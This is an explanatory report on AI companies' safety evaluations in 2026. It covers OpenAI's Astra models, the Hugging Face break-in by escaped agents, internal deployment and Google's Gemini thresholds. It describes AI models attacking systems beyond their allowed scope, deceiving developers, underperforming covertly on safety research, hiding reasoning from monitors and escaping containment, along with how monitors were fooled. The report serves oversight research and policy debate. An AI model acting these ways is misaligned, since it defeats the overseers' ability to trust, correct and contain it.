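Customers would have seen Sol behave like this less often than in the 56% of difficult tasks recorded in the hacking test, because OpenAI ran the test without the usual safeguards. OpenAI found that the instructions and software surrounding its models in ChatGPT could make such attacks more than 100 times rarer. The last row is closer to ordinary use and shows a smaller improvement. A simulation based on past programming work by OpenAI's staff also produced about half as many serious warnings for Astra as for Sol.

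OpenAI says it built no training tasks to imitate this test or the incident, though it penalised cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks. It did not write the tests with warnings until Astra had finished training. That makes the results better evidence of a general improvement than Sonnet 4.5's blackmail score. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a caution that the hacking test used only two planted systems and so provided little evidence about other kinds of task.

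It is less clear how much of the improvement came from the break-in. Astra was released 46 days after the alert and was ready for testing in less than three weeks. OpenAI strengthened Astra's safety training during the pause, but it also attributes the model's good behaviour to several long-running projects. Some of these changed Astra's pre-training, which OpenAI would hardly have had time to repeat after the alert. The incident probably changed the last part of Astra's training, but most of the gain probably came from older research.

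Later models should benefit more. In late August OpenAI was expanding its use of graders that check how a model completed a task and reward it for stopping when a task is broken or impossible. It was also building training tasks to teach agents to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents. These changes address the causes OpenAI had found in July, and it said it was already including many of them in its next generation of models.

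### The UK institute's contrary results

The UK AI Security Institute ran a similar test on Astra and got a different result. It simulated difficult hacking exercises in which someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident, basing them on recent cases of models attacking real open-source software projects. Astra attacked outside projects in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention the internet. It sometimes invented identities to deceive the projects' developers. When the instructions more clearly ruled out internet access, it attacked outside projects in 2 of 500 runs.

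Astra often asked for permission, but it sometimes went ahead after only automated replies. In a group of runs chosen as likely to cause trouble, its reasoning always covered what the exercise allowed, so it had not simply overlooked the limits.

Both results could be accurate. The forbidden system in OpenAI's test was part of the evaluation, while the institute's forbidden targets were outside projects. A model could learn to leave a test's systems alone without learning to leave other people's systems alone. Clear rules also made a large difference, as they did for Claude in the Siren tests. This is somewhat reassuring, but the Hugging Face agents had escaped from a test whose designers thought the limits were obvious.

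Astra often wrote that it suspected the exercise was a simulation, which it was. The institute could not yet tell whether the model would hold back if it thought the targets were real. But Mythos 5 had also written that it suspected a simulation, while it was attacking real systems.

### Astra became harder to monitor

The monitors that OpenAI expanded after the break-in rely heavily on a model's written reasoning. Astra's reasoning was less useful to them than Sol's because it was shorter and more often left out the evidence they need.

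Astra also had much more control over what it wrote in its reasoning. OpenAI gave models instructions about how to reason, such as avoiding certain words or thinking about something unrelated. In passages of similar length, GPT-5.5 followed these instructions 1.7% of the time, Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%. On one trivia question, Astra filled its reasoning with a description of sunlight on a desk and then gave the right answer. A model that can do this on request could in principle do it to hide something.

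Astra also needed written reasoning less than Sol did. The UK institute estimated that, without writing any steps, Sol could solve mathematics problems that would take a person 3.6 minutes about half the time, while Astra could do the same for problems that would take a person 30.9 minutes, though it may have seen some of the problems in training.

In one experiment, OpenAI told Astra to attack a planted target and mentioned that a monitor was reading its reasoning. Astra then wrote much less reasoning, and the monitor missed some of the attacks. A monitor that could also see Astra's actions caught every attack. Monitoring actions works when the action is obviously bad, such as an attack, but much less well when a model deliberately does a job badly, because an honest failure looks the same. OpenAI also asked Sol and Astra to underperform on a test of dangerous knowledge and conceal it. A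 monitor reading their reasoning caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate mistakes but under 11% of Astra's. OpenAI wrote that if Astra tried this in earnest, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably."

The company found no sign that Astra could hide complicated reasoning inside innocent-looking text. It was fairly confident that it had not caused the problem by grading the model's reasoning directly. It released Astra because the model behaved better in its other tests. It promised not to accept a decline in monitoring beyond a certain limit, which it did not specify, without new evidence of good behaviour.

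This weakens the case for the release somewhat, because OpenAI was relying on the model's good behaviour while losing one of its best ways to check that behaviour. Astra also mentioned that it might be in a test more often than Sol did. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found such remarks in 41% to 51% of Astra's runs, depending on how long the model was allowed to think. Apollo had only three days for its tests, and concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were little evidence either way.

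### GPT-6.1 cancelled and GPT-6.2 released

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. On 28 September 2026, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had cancelled the release. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at the company, said the model had fallen short of its standards in alignment tests. According to the Wall Street Journal, GPT-6.1 was more deceptive and had trouble staying within what it was authorised to do.

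This is the strongest example in OpenAI's record of using a test to decide when to stop. The company found the problem in a planned test before release, and it gave up a finished product when it could have relied on extra monitoring. The break-in probably influenced the decision. The July agents had exceeded their task's limits, and OpenAI had since raised its standards for staying within them and introduced alignment tests that could block a model even from internal use.

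Cancelling GPT-6.1 also showed that Astra's good behaviour was not secure. Within about a month of Astra's release, the next version of the same model had lost enough of that behaviour to fail.

GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), OpenAI reported that the two new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated office work. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention an obstacle that blocked their work, such as a missing file. This kind of honesty had improved sharply in the previous generation. When OpenAI gave models a broken search tool, Sol had failed to mention it ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra.

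OpenAI added instructions to Codex that greatly reduce these omissions, the same kind of fix it had used for the goblins in GPT-5.5. The system card, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), also reports more signs that GPT-6.2 Astra recognised tests, and says that in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. In September, OpenAI had called the loss of monitorability a serious concern, and at least part of the problem got worse in the next release.

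### Poor work on safety research

OpenAI published its most worrying finding about GPT-6 Astra in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026) on 4 November, two months after the model's release. Staff had seen Astra abandon working solutions and invent obstacles while helping with safety research. OpenAI tested for this with matched programming tasks. Astra completed about 16% of the graded items when the work was presented as research into making models more capable, but about 10% when it was presented as safety research. Astra did not say that it was holding back. GPT-5.6 Sol had shown almost no gap between the two.

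The drop was linked to the model's ethical doubts about the work. Some tasks involved teaching models to evade monitors, for example, and OpenAI thought it would arguably have been right for the model to refuse many of the tasks openly. That makes the motive more sympathetic, but the secrecy is still a serious fault. A researcher who doesn't know why the work is poor may conclude that a good idea has failed, whereas an open refusal would let them explain the purpose of the work or ask someone else.

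The outside tests in September had suggested the opposite. The UK institute found no case of Astra sabotaging safety research, and very few refusals. In a simulated research task at Apollo, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. Those tests covered sabotage and false data, which leave clearer evidence than low effort does. OpenAI's monitors also mostly missed the behaviour, as the company's September results on deliberate underperformance had suggested they would.

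The gap grew during reinforcement learning, but OpenAI did not find the exact cause, so it did not know what to change. This fault also makes it harder to learn from one model how to fix the next. AI does a growing share of the research at leading companies, and a company that uses Astra to study its models' faults, where it most needs good answers, may get worse ones.

### Planned tests, accidents and blame

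Sorting OpenAI's main decisions by what prompted them gives a fairly even split.

| Decision in 2026 | Main cause |
|---|---|
| Treat GPT-5.3-Codex as High, February | Plan announced in December |
| Halt risky research work and pause some training, July and August | Break-in |
| Monitor tool use in training and tests for models at Sol's level or above, August | Break-in |
| Pause Astra work that fell short of security rules, August | Planned test |
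| Limit access to Astra's hacking abilities, September | Planned test |
| Cancel GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Planned test, probably under standards raised after the break-in |

Planned tests measured models' capabilities well, and OpenAI had decided in advance how to respond to the results. But until August, it mostly learned about dangerous conduct by accident. ExploitGym was a planned test of hacking skill and wasn't designed to show whether agents would attack another company. After the break-in, OpenAI began testing for that conduct, and within two months such tests had led it to stop a release. The tests then missed covert underperformance, which staff noticed while the model was in use.

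OpenAI did not need to release a model publicly to learn any of the lessons from July. The agents escaped during internal use, and most of the damage came from a model that was never meant for customers.

OpenAI calls the break-in a "warning shot" and says it should never have happened. It accepts that early signs should have led to a faster response, and has written clearer rules about who must respond to a warning and who can stop a run. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company also plans to revise its Preparedness Framework. That seems necessary, since Sol's High rating for hacking ability did not lead OpenAI to monitor it during the July evaluation.

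California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). OpenAI's own timeline supports the state's case. Agents had reached the internet in May and gained administrator access to the shared service in June, yet OpenAI restarted the evaluations in July without its monitors. OpenAI can answer that the agents used previously unknown flaws and that it had tested the sandbox beforehand. The exact route to Hugging Face was therefore hard to foresee, but OpenAI could have foreseen another escape after the incidents in May and June.

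One of the three outside investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". That may be too gloomy, because OpenAI has since found and disclosed covert underperformance. But the July agents were unusually easy to study because they wrote down their plans in their reasoning and on a message board. Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra can reveal much less, so OpenAI could learn far less from a similar failure.

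## Models used inside companies before release

A list of public releases omits some of the models AI companies use and shows the rest late. OpenAI never meant to sell the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face, so people who followed only the company's public releases could not have foreseen the damage. Companies also use the models they do sell before customers can, often for weeks or months.

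METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) pointed out that most safety frameworks of the time concentrated on testing before public release. An AI model can do harm while only its developer is using it, as OpenAI's agents did, and thieves can steal its weights before release. Testing before release suits products like cars and toys, which mainly endanger the people who buy them.

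### When staff got Mythos, and when the public did

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, 19 days after the company released Opus 4.6. Many partners had the model some weeks before Anthropic announced it on 7 April. Anthropic never released Mythos Preview to the public. It released Opus 4.7, a weaker model, after its staff had been using Mythos Preview for seven weeks. Fable 5, which is comparable to Mythos Preview, came out on 9 June, 105 days after staff began using Mythos Preview.

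*Over eight months of progress in two* estimates from one of Anthropic's charts that Opus 4.6 scored about 153 on the company's version of the Epoch index and Mythos Preview about 161. That eight-point gain would have taken roughly six months at the earlier pace, but took two judging by public dates. However, Anthropic's staff had Mythos within three weeks of Opus 4.6's release, so much of the gain had probably been made by then, although the early version may have scored lower than the one Anthropic announced.

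### A lead of about five points

METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic charts internal snapshots (versions of a model saved during its development) alongside the public models. It dates each snapshot from the day most Anthropic employees could use it. In *If it's not safe for the public*, Brinton used the chart to compare internal and public scores for each day from late February, when staff got the early Mythos, to late September, when they got a snapshot identified only as "Model 4". The internal models were ahead by an average of about 5 points, or 5.4 after allowing for the weeks in June when Fable 5 was offline.

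The lead grows when staff get a new model and shrinks when the public gets it, so an average can hide large swings. A company that was 8 points ahead for two months and 2 points ahead for the next two would average 5, the same as a company that stayed 5 points ahead for all four months.

*Over eight months of progress in two* reports that Anthropic's own scores rose by 15.5 points a year before Opus 4.5 and by 28.8 points a year from then until Mythos Preview. Five points is nearly four months of progress at the old rate (5 ÷ 15.5 = 0.32 years) but about two months at the new one. The faster rate is probably the better guide to 2026, since METR also found that the rate of progress had roughly doubled. Two months is about the usual gap between Anthropic's flagships, so the public was on average around one generation behind the staff.

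This is a rough estimate for one company while it was deliberately withholding a model. It could be too low, because some researchers presumably used each snapshot before most employees could. The index compares only the models, but companies can also run them with far more computing power than customers can. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, puts the difference at "like 10,000x". That is clearly not a measurement, but he is right that the difference is large, because a company can run thousands of agents on a problem for days.

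Even specialists can misjudge progress inside a company. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack, had expected AI to speed up research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

### Checks before staff use a model

According to the Mythos system card, Anthropic ran a 24-hour alignment review of an early version of the model before opening it to wide internal use, the first time the company had done this. That is enough time to run automated tests, but not to find a fault that appears only after weeks of real work.

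In 2026, OpenAI introduced an alignment test that can stop its own staff from using a model. It also closely monitors the models that staff do use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes its wider set of methods: fixed tests for known risks, monitoring during training and internal use, simulated deployment, and audits in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. It discusses evaluation awareness as a difficulty for the fixed tests, so passing them is only partly reassuring.

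A test before internal use also comes too late for some dangers. OpenAI's agents left their first notes for one another during training, before any such test would have happened. Gioino (2026) reported in *'We can't trust them completely'* that in late September the company disclosed another escape and paused training for the second time in three months.

Gioino also quotes Alan Chan, a researcher at GovAI, who said that models inside the companies "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing" and that some internal safeguards had not been switched on. Testers can have a good reason to switch safeguards off, since they must let a model try to hack to find out how well it can. But the danger is then greatest during the test, when the model has the fewest restrictions. Chan thought companies' published evaluations might not represent the conditions in which they had used their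 models.

The law gives outsiders little help here, since California's reporting rule on internal use does not make a company wait for a reply.

### METR's first Frontier Risk Report

In the spring of 2026, METR tried a different way of looking inside companies. Its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) had set out a plan to assess each company as a whole, rather than test one model as it went on sale. METR would repeat the assessments regularly and combine the results into a public report on the industry.

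Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the first round. According to METR's *Progress Report March–June 2026*, all four let METR use their most capable internal models and told it how they were using AI agents internally. METR also learned how they monitored those agents, and some companies privately reported incidents of misbehaviour. Technical details of the models helped METR judge how much hard reasoning a model could do without writing it down, which affects how well a monitor can follow that reasoning.

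A METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic testing its monitoring software by playing the part of a misbehaving model. The researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also been able to read the researcher's notes, as they can usually read a model's reasoning. Nobody could have run this test on a public model through an ordinary customer account.

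METR concluded that agents inside the companies could plausibly have started a small operation without permission, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it going against a determined effort to shut it down.

Readers could not check all of this, because the internal models and much of the information about their use were not public. METR also relied heavily on what the companies told it. A company can report only the incidents it has noticed, and Anthropic did not find its January break-in until August.

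The report covered February and March and came out on 19 May, about seven weeks after that period ended. By then, OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 and Anthropic had released Opus 4.7. But Anthropic's internal models led its public ones by about two months, slightly longer than the report's delay. A report on internal models can therefore still give outsiders early notice of abilities they have not yet seen.

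### Waiting before internal use

Dario Amodei has proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days after training a frontier model before using it for AI research. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) reports that Anthropic has committed to a 14-day version. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, because it would slow the loop in which each model helps build the next.

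annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, works out how a law might do this:

- The developer sends an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint of the model's exact weights, which starts the clock.
- For a fixed number of days, perhaps 10 at first and eventually 90, staff may use that version only for safety testing.
- The rule covers any family of models once one version is substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. Developers that wrongly claim an exemption pay a penalty.
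- In an emergency, the auditor can let staff use one named version early, for instance to fight a harmful model that is already loose.

The hash lets the auditor confirm later which model the developer tested without learning how the model works. Deciding what counts as "substantially more capable" would be much harder, and a developer would have a strong incentive to understate the improvement.

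The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has suggested a far stricter rule that would allow only models trained at least nine months earlier to help with AI research. The table applies these ideas to Mythos Preview, assuming that time would have been counted from 24 February.

| Rule | Earliest use of Mythos Preview for AI research |
|---|---|
| What Anthropic did | 24 February 2026 |
| 14-day wait | 10 March |
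| 60-day wait | 25 April |
| 90-day wait | 25 May |
| Nine-month wait | 24 November |

With a 60-day wait, Anthropic's researchers would have started using Mythos after the Glasswing partners did, unless the wait applied to partners too. The nine-month rule would be a heavy burden because, at Anthropic's recent pace, its researchers would be working with models about 22 points behind its best. That gap is several times the lead they now have over the public.

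Shorter waits may instead achieve too little. Gould and Bostock put them into the AI Futures Project's model of how AI speeds up its own development. In that model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. Both delays are shorter than the extra year or two that Amodei had hoped pacing might gain. The effect is small because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. A wait would slow research more after a jump as large as the one to Mythos.

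Besides buying time for the whole world, a wait would give the company itself time to test a model before trusting it with important systems, and even two weeks is a large improvement on one day. But companies have discovered some of their models' most important faults by using them for ordinary work. OpenAI's staff noticed Astra's poor work on safety research this way. Sixty days of standard tests might have missed the problem and delayed its discovery by 60 days. To be worthwhile, the testing period would have to include realistic work under close supervision.

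The rule could also discourage testing if badly designed. annawang considered making developers stop training the next version while they tested the current one, but rejected this because a developer could avoid interruptions by submitting fewer versions. The pause would also let improvements in method accumulate, so progress might be sudden once training resumed.

A company or country that waits alone risks falling behind its rivals. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a complete stop, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, and asks for legislation that includes a limit on how fast AI can improve itself. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with Amodei that the United States has enough of an advantage over China to take reasonable precautions.

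### Letting only released models do research

Brinton proposes a simpler rule, under which a company could use a model for its own AI research only after releasing it to the public. He argues that this would let outsiders see how far AI had progressed, while still allowing companies to sell their models and the United States to keep its lead over China. He accepts that the rule would not slow progress enough by itself.

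By Brinton's own estimate of the lead, his rule would set Anthropic's researchers back about two months on average, so at first it would slow them about as much as a 60-day wait. But his rule would also give a company a reason to release a model sooner, perhaps before its safeguards were ready, so that its best researchers could use it, whereas a company under a fixed wait gains nothing by releasing early. Under Brinton's rule, Anthropic would have had to choose in February between releasing a model with dangerous hacking skills and working without it for months.

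The rule would also need to define "released". For example, it is unclear whether releasing a restricted version such as Fable 5 should allow staff to use the less restricted Mythos 5. If so, a company could sell a model with filters so strict, or at a price so high, that hardly anyone outside could learn what it could do. Otherwise, researchers would have to work with a model that refused some legitimate requests, including many about security.

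### Evaluators inside the companies

Another approach is to let companies use their newest models before release, but with independent evaluators inside to watch. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, reported for the Associated Press that most of what the public knows about AI's risks has come from the companies, which the Trump administration has encouraged to police themselves. Amodei wants the law to require embedded evaluators with employee-like access. He says Anthropic voluntarily committed to this and has begun working with such evaluators.

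OpenAI started its own pilot in November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the four groups that are to examine how well its models are aligned and how well its safeguards and monitoring work. The arrangement includes a secure on-site workspace, conversations with employees, and a procedure for settling disputes. OpenAI also set rules on conflicts of interest, including "cool off periods", and on when the evaluators may publish.

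These evaluators could notice problems that never reach a system card. Someone with access to OpenAI's internal discussions in late May might have heard about the agents' notes and asked who had been told. But it is hard for evaluators to get the access an employee has. METR spent 11 weeks assessing Anthropic, but Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the evaluators did not have unrestricted access to the company's internal systems or unreleased models.

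Secrecy causes more trouble when evaluators publish their findings. METR wrote that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were unsure what to make of it. Other experts should especially examine evidence like this, since they might interpret it differently. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but preferred a redacted report to none. He also endorsed journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the redacted material.

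Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that evaluators should publish as much evidence as they can, rather than a verdict on whether a company is safe. She thinks that the companies' claims are still too vague to verify and that there is no agreed way to measure the risk of losing control of AI. Published details would let companies copy one another's safety methods, which is awkward for competitors to arrange privately. They would also help outsiders tell a rigorous evaluator from one that a company picked for being overly friendly.

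Anthropic's worry about helping rivals applies much less to a record of pre-use checks than to findings about how to speed up research, where it is strongest. A company could publish which checks it ran before its staff used a model, the results, and who decided to continue, all without revealing how it trained any model.

### Models that staff think unsafe to release

The gap between internal and public models may be about to grow. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe to release*, Mills reported for Axios on 24 November 2026 that more than two dozen sources saw a dangerously widening gap between AI's power and people's control over it. According to the passage quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic, OpenAI Employees Fear Models Are Too Unsafe to Ever Release* (2026), many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed that their most powerful internal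 models could be safely released.

The sources described models far more capable than anything on sale. Faisal's *Anthropic and OpenAI Staff Question Whether Their Most Powerful AI Models...* (2026) summarises the three options staff were debating: keep future frontier models for internal use, sell narrower products with limited outside access, or stop training more powerful models. Neither company had announced a plan to do any of these.

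Two dozen sources is a lot for one news story, but the two companies employ thousands, and "many" could mean a small minority. The sources may also have been unusually worried, since happy employees have less reason to talk to a reporter. But they were close to models that outsiders could not test, and OpenAI had already cancelled one release over alignment.

Keeping a dangerous model inside the company would stop customers from misusing it, but would do much less to stop it from escaping. Some of the sources said the most advanced models were difficult or even impossible to contain during internal testing. Nobody outside the company could examine the model, and the company's researchers could use it to build a stronger one. Brinton's proposal, posted the day the Axios story appeared, would prohibit that use, because it treats a model too dangerous to release as also too dangerous to use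 for AI research.

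## The record at Google DeepMind, xAI, Meta and Chinese developers

Most of the evidence about OpenAI and Anthropic comes from documents the two companies published or from outsiders they gave access. Other developers publish less, which doesn't necessarily mean they test less. A company that reports no test result may have kept the result private or never run the test, and outsiders can usually tell which only if the company explains. In 2025, for example, xAI wrote that it had not evaluated whether its Grok models could help with radiological or nuclear weapons.

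### Policies and documents

Sixteen companies agreed in May 2024 to publish a safety framework, and four more joined them later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies that had published one by December 2025, including Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, three of the leading Chinese developers, were not among them. A company with a framework can still release a model without reporting any tests.

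A second comparison, Samadi's *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* (2026), covers eight release documents for particular models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, along with the companies' safety frameworks. Samadi asked whether a reader could follow the reasoning from a test result, through a threshold and a safeguard, to the decision to release. Anthropic's document for Claude Opus 4 and Meta's for Muse Spark did well by this standard. Google's short model card for Gemini 3 Pro did less well by itself, because most of the evidence was in a separate report.

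Samadi's comparison measures how clearly a company explains itself, and a company can clearly explain a dangerous model. Still, outsiders need clear documents to tell whether a finding about one model changed the next.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro and its late card

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and called it the company's most capable model yet. Two weeks later, Fortune (2025) reported that Google had published no model card, its equivalent of a system card. Critics said this broke promises Google made to the US government in 2023 and at an international summit in 2024.

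Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) is dated 16 April, 22 days after the model's release. Google promised in the card to publish separate reports on dangerous capabilities "at regular cadences, including one coming soon". The introduction to the 9 May update no longer contained that promise.

The missing model card mattered more because Gemini 2.5 Pro was the first Google model to reach one of the company's alert thresholds. These thresholds warn that a model might reach a "critical capability level" before the next assessment. Google's framework defines this as a level at which a model could cause severe harm unless the company adds safeguards. According to Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for hacking, and further analysis confirmed that it had not reached the critical level.

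Google may well have known this before the release, but the public had access to the model for three weeks with no way to find out.

### What followed the hacking alert

The alert changed how Google handled later models, most clearly in testing. Access did not change until the second half of 2026.

| Model | Hacking result | Handling |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | Reached the alert threshold | Analysis to rule out the critical level |
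| Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | Solved 11 of 12 hard challenges and 0 of 13 harder ones | Kept its safeguards; general release |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, February 2026 | Stronger than Gemini 3 Pro, but no score published | Extra hacking tests; general release |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, May 2026 | Below the critical level | Extra hacking tests; general release |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash, July 2026 | Below the critical level | Extra hacking tests and stronger safeguards; general release |
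| Gemini 4 Argon, October 2026 | Found a critical flaw in software used by hospitals | Vetted defenders first |

The Gemini 2.5 models had solved 6 of the 12 hard challenges, each of which covers a single difficult step in an attack, such as writing code to exploit a known flaw. Google expected the set to become too easy, so it worked with an outside company on 13 harder challenges that simulate whole attacks. Gemini 3 Pro solved nearly all of the old challenges and none of the new ones. Without the new set, Google would have known only that the model was above the alert threshold. Anthropic had no such replacement ready when its tests of automated research became too easy.

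These scores are less precise than they look because the number of attempts varies. Google gives a model between 10 and 200 attempts at a challenge, depending on the model and the difficulty, and counts the challenge as solved if any attempt works. A model that succeeds once in 50 tries would have an 18% chance of solving a challenge in 10 attempts and a 98% chance in 200. Allowing repeated attempts is a sensible way to look for danger, because attackers can also try again. Gemini 3 Pro solved two of the 11 challenges by an unintended shortcut, and Google cautiously counted them because its experts thought the model could probably have solved them properly.

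Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) explains that the alerts serve as a "safety buffer". Like Anthropic's old sixfold buffer, this one makes it safe to wait between tests only while models stay below the alert threshold. Once a model has passed that threshold, any later model could reach the critical level, so Google has to test each new one directly. It did so with Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the card gives the earlier alert as the reason.

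In this case, a finding about one model clearly changed a decision about its successors. But by the summer of 2026, Google's models had been above the hacking threshold for more than a year, so outsiders learn little from hearing that another model is above it. They now need to know how close each model is to the critical level. The Gemini 3.1 Pro card reports an increase in hacking ability over Gemini 3 Pro, so Google clearly ran the test, but the card gives no score, and readers can't tell whether the new model solved any of the 13 harder challenges.

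There is no public sign that the hacking alert made Google delay a model or change its training to limit its hacking ability. Google's position is that neither was necessary, because no model had reached the critical level. That is consistent with its framework, but outsiders cannot check whether a model has reached that level. Google defines it as enough help with major cyberattacks to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale", and its experts decide whether a model meets that definition.

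### The biology alert that switched off

Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (August 2025) covers a version of Gemini that spends longer reasoning. Deep Think set off the hacking alert and a second one, for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. At first Google could not rule out that the model had reached the critical level for these weapons, but later analysis convinced the company that it had not.

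In September 2025 Google revised its framework to put more weight on the harm a model might add in the real world and less on ability alone. Two months later it reported that Gemini 3 Pro was below the weapons alert. Gemini 3 Pro did significantly better than Deep Think on multiple-choice biology questions, and about as well on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments. The alert seems to have stopped because Google changed the framework, since Gemini 3 Pro was no less capable than Deep Think on these tests.

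The change may still have been an improvement. Multiple-choice scores are a poor guide to whether a novice could build a weapon, and Google had better evidence by then. It used early results from a randomised trial in which novices did laboratory work, some with AI models including Gemini 2.5 Pro and others with only the internet. This is a good example of learning from one model to judge the next, although Gemini 3 Pro was stronger than the model in the trial. Google also kept its weapons safeguards. But it redefined a threshold soon after a model had come close to it, as Anthropic did with novel weapons in 2026, and the new rule made the old and new results hard to compare.

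### Deception in Gemini 3 Pro

Outside testers found that Gemini 3 Pro had a "substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances". Google agreed that users might occasionally notice this, but thought it very unlikely to cause severe harm because the model was bad at avoiding oversight (it solved 1 of 4 challenges in Google's tests) and at working out its own situation (3 of 11).

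Gemini 3.1 Pro came out 93 days later. It almost always solved three of the situational challenges that no earlier model had solved consistently. It was inconsistent on the others, and its results on avoiding oversight were about the same as before, so it remained below the alert threshold. But part of Google's reason for not worrying about the deception had weakened within one generation. The Gemini 3.1 Pro card does not mention the deception finding, so it is unclear whether anyone repeated the test.

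The tendency probably persisted, since Gemini 3.1 Pro often sabotaged the experiment in Lynch and colleagues' research scenario. That was a different test, so the result can't show whether the model was more or less deceptive than its predecessor.

Google did not name the testers who reported the deception. Zvi Mowshowitz objected because named testers could at least confirm that Google had described their findings fairly. The outside testers had worked with a slightly earlier version of Gemini 3 Pro. Google's own checks found no material change in ability between that version and the released one.

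### When one assessment covers several models

Google did not repeat its full assessment for every new model in 2026. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026) relies on the results for Gemini 3.1 Pro, on the grounds that the newer and cheaper model had no meaningful new abilities in the areas the framework covers. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026) uses the same argument. Google ran extra hacking tests on both models because of the earlier alerts.

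This saves effort when a new model is no more dangerous, but the argument looks weak for Gemini 3.6 Flash because Google's own comparison shows large gains over Gemini 3.1 Pro in skills that AI research requires.

| Test | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Gemini 3.6 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long software tasks (DeepSWE) | 12% | 37% | 49% |
| Machine learning engineering (MLE-Bench) | 42.6% | 49.7% | 63.9% |

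Automated AI research is one of the dangers in Google's framework. The company judges it mainly by a different benchmark. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 1.27 times as well as a human-written solution on that benchmark, which was still below the alert threshold. Gemini 3.6 Flash might have scored no higher. Google wrote that its assessments had found no material increase, so it had some evidence, but the card doesn't include a score that would let readers check this.

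Google did assess a later model in this family, Gemini 3.7 Flash, afresh under the April 2026 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* refers back to that evaluation. The April 2026 version added "tracked capability levels", which cover significant risks that may appear below the critical levels. This addition is sensible because a company with only a critical level can report for several generations that its models have not reached it, while the danger grows.

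Google also strengthened its safeguards against weapons and hacking requests in Gemini 3.6 Flash to make the model harder to jailbreak. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* likewise mentions recently strengthened safeguards. Google does not tie these improvements to a particular finding, and it had been working on jailbreaks anyway.

### Gemini 4 and vetted defenders

Google's releases changed most in who got a model first. In July 2026, Google announced a specialised model for finding and fixing software flaws, and limited it to governments and trusted partners because attackers could also use it. *Google Released Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber AI* (Paganini, 2026) described the plan as a pilot programme.

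Google then took the same approach with its flagship, Gemini 4 Argon, offering it first to selected cyber defenders through its Fairwind Program (Kovacs, 2026, *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*). Four weeks later it did the same with Gemini 4 Carbon, which scored 88.2% on a test of finding and exploiting software flaws (Kovacs, 2026, *Google Touts Powerful Cybersecurity Capabilities in Gemini 4 Carbon Model*). In February, by contrast, Google had put Gemini 3.1 Pro straight into its consumer app even though the model was above the alert threshold for hacking ability.

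The alerts may have contributed to this change, but Google also had other reasons to make it. Anthropic and OpenAI had already limited who could use their models' hacking abilities, and the US government had intervened in releases by both companies. Google could have learned as much from its rivals' models as from its own. That would still be learning from one frontier model before releasing the next, but this possibility makes Google's own tests a less likely cause of the change.

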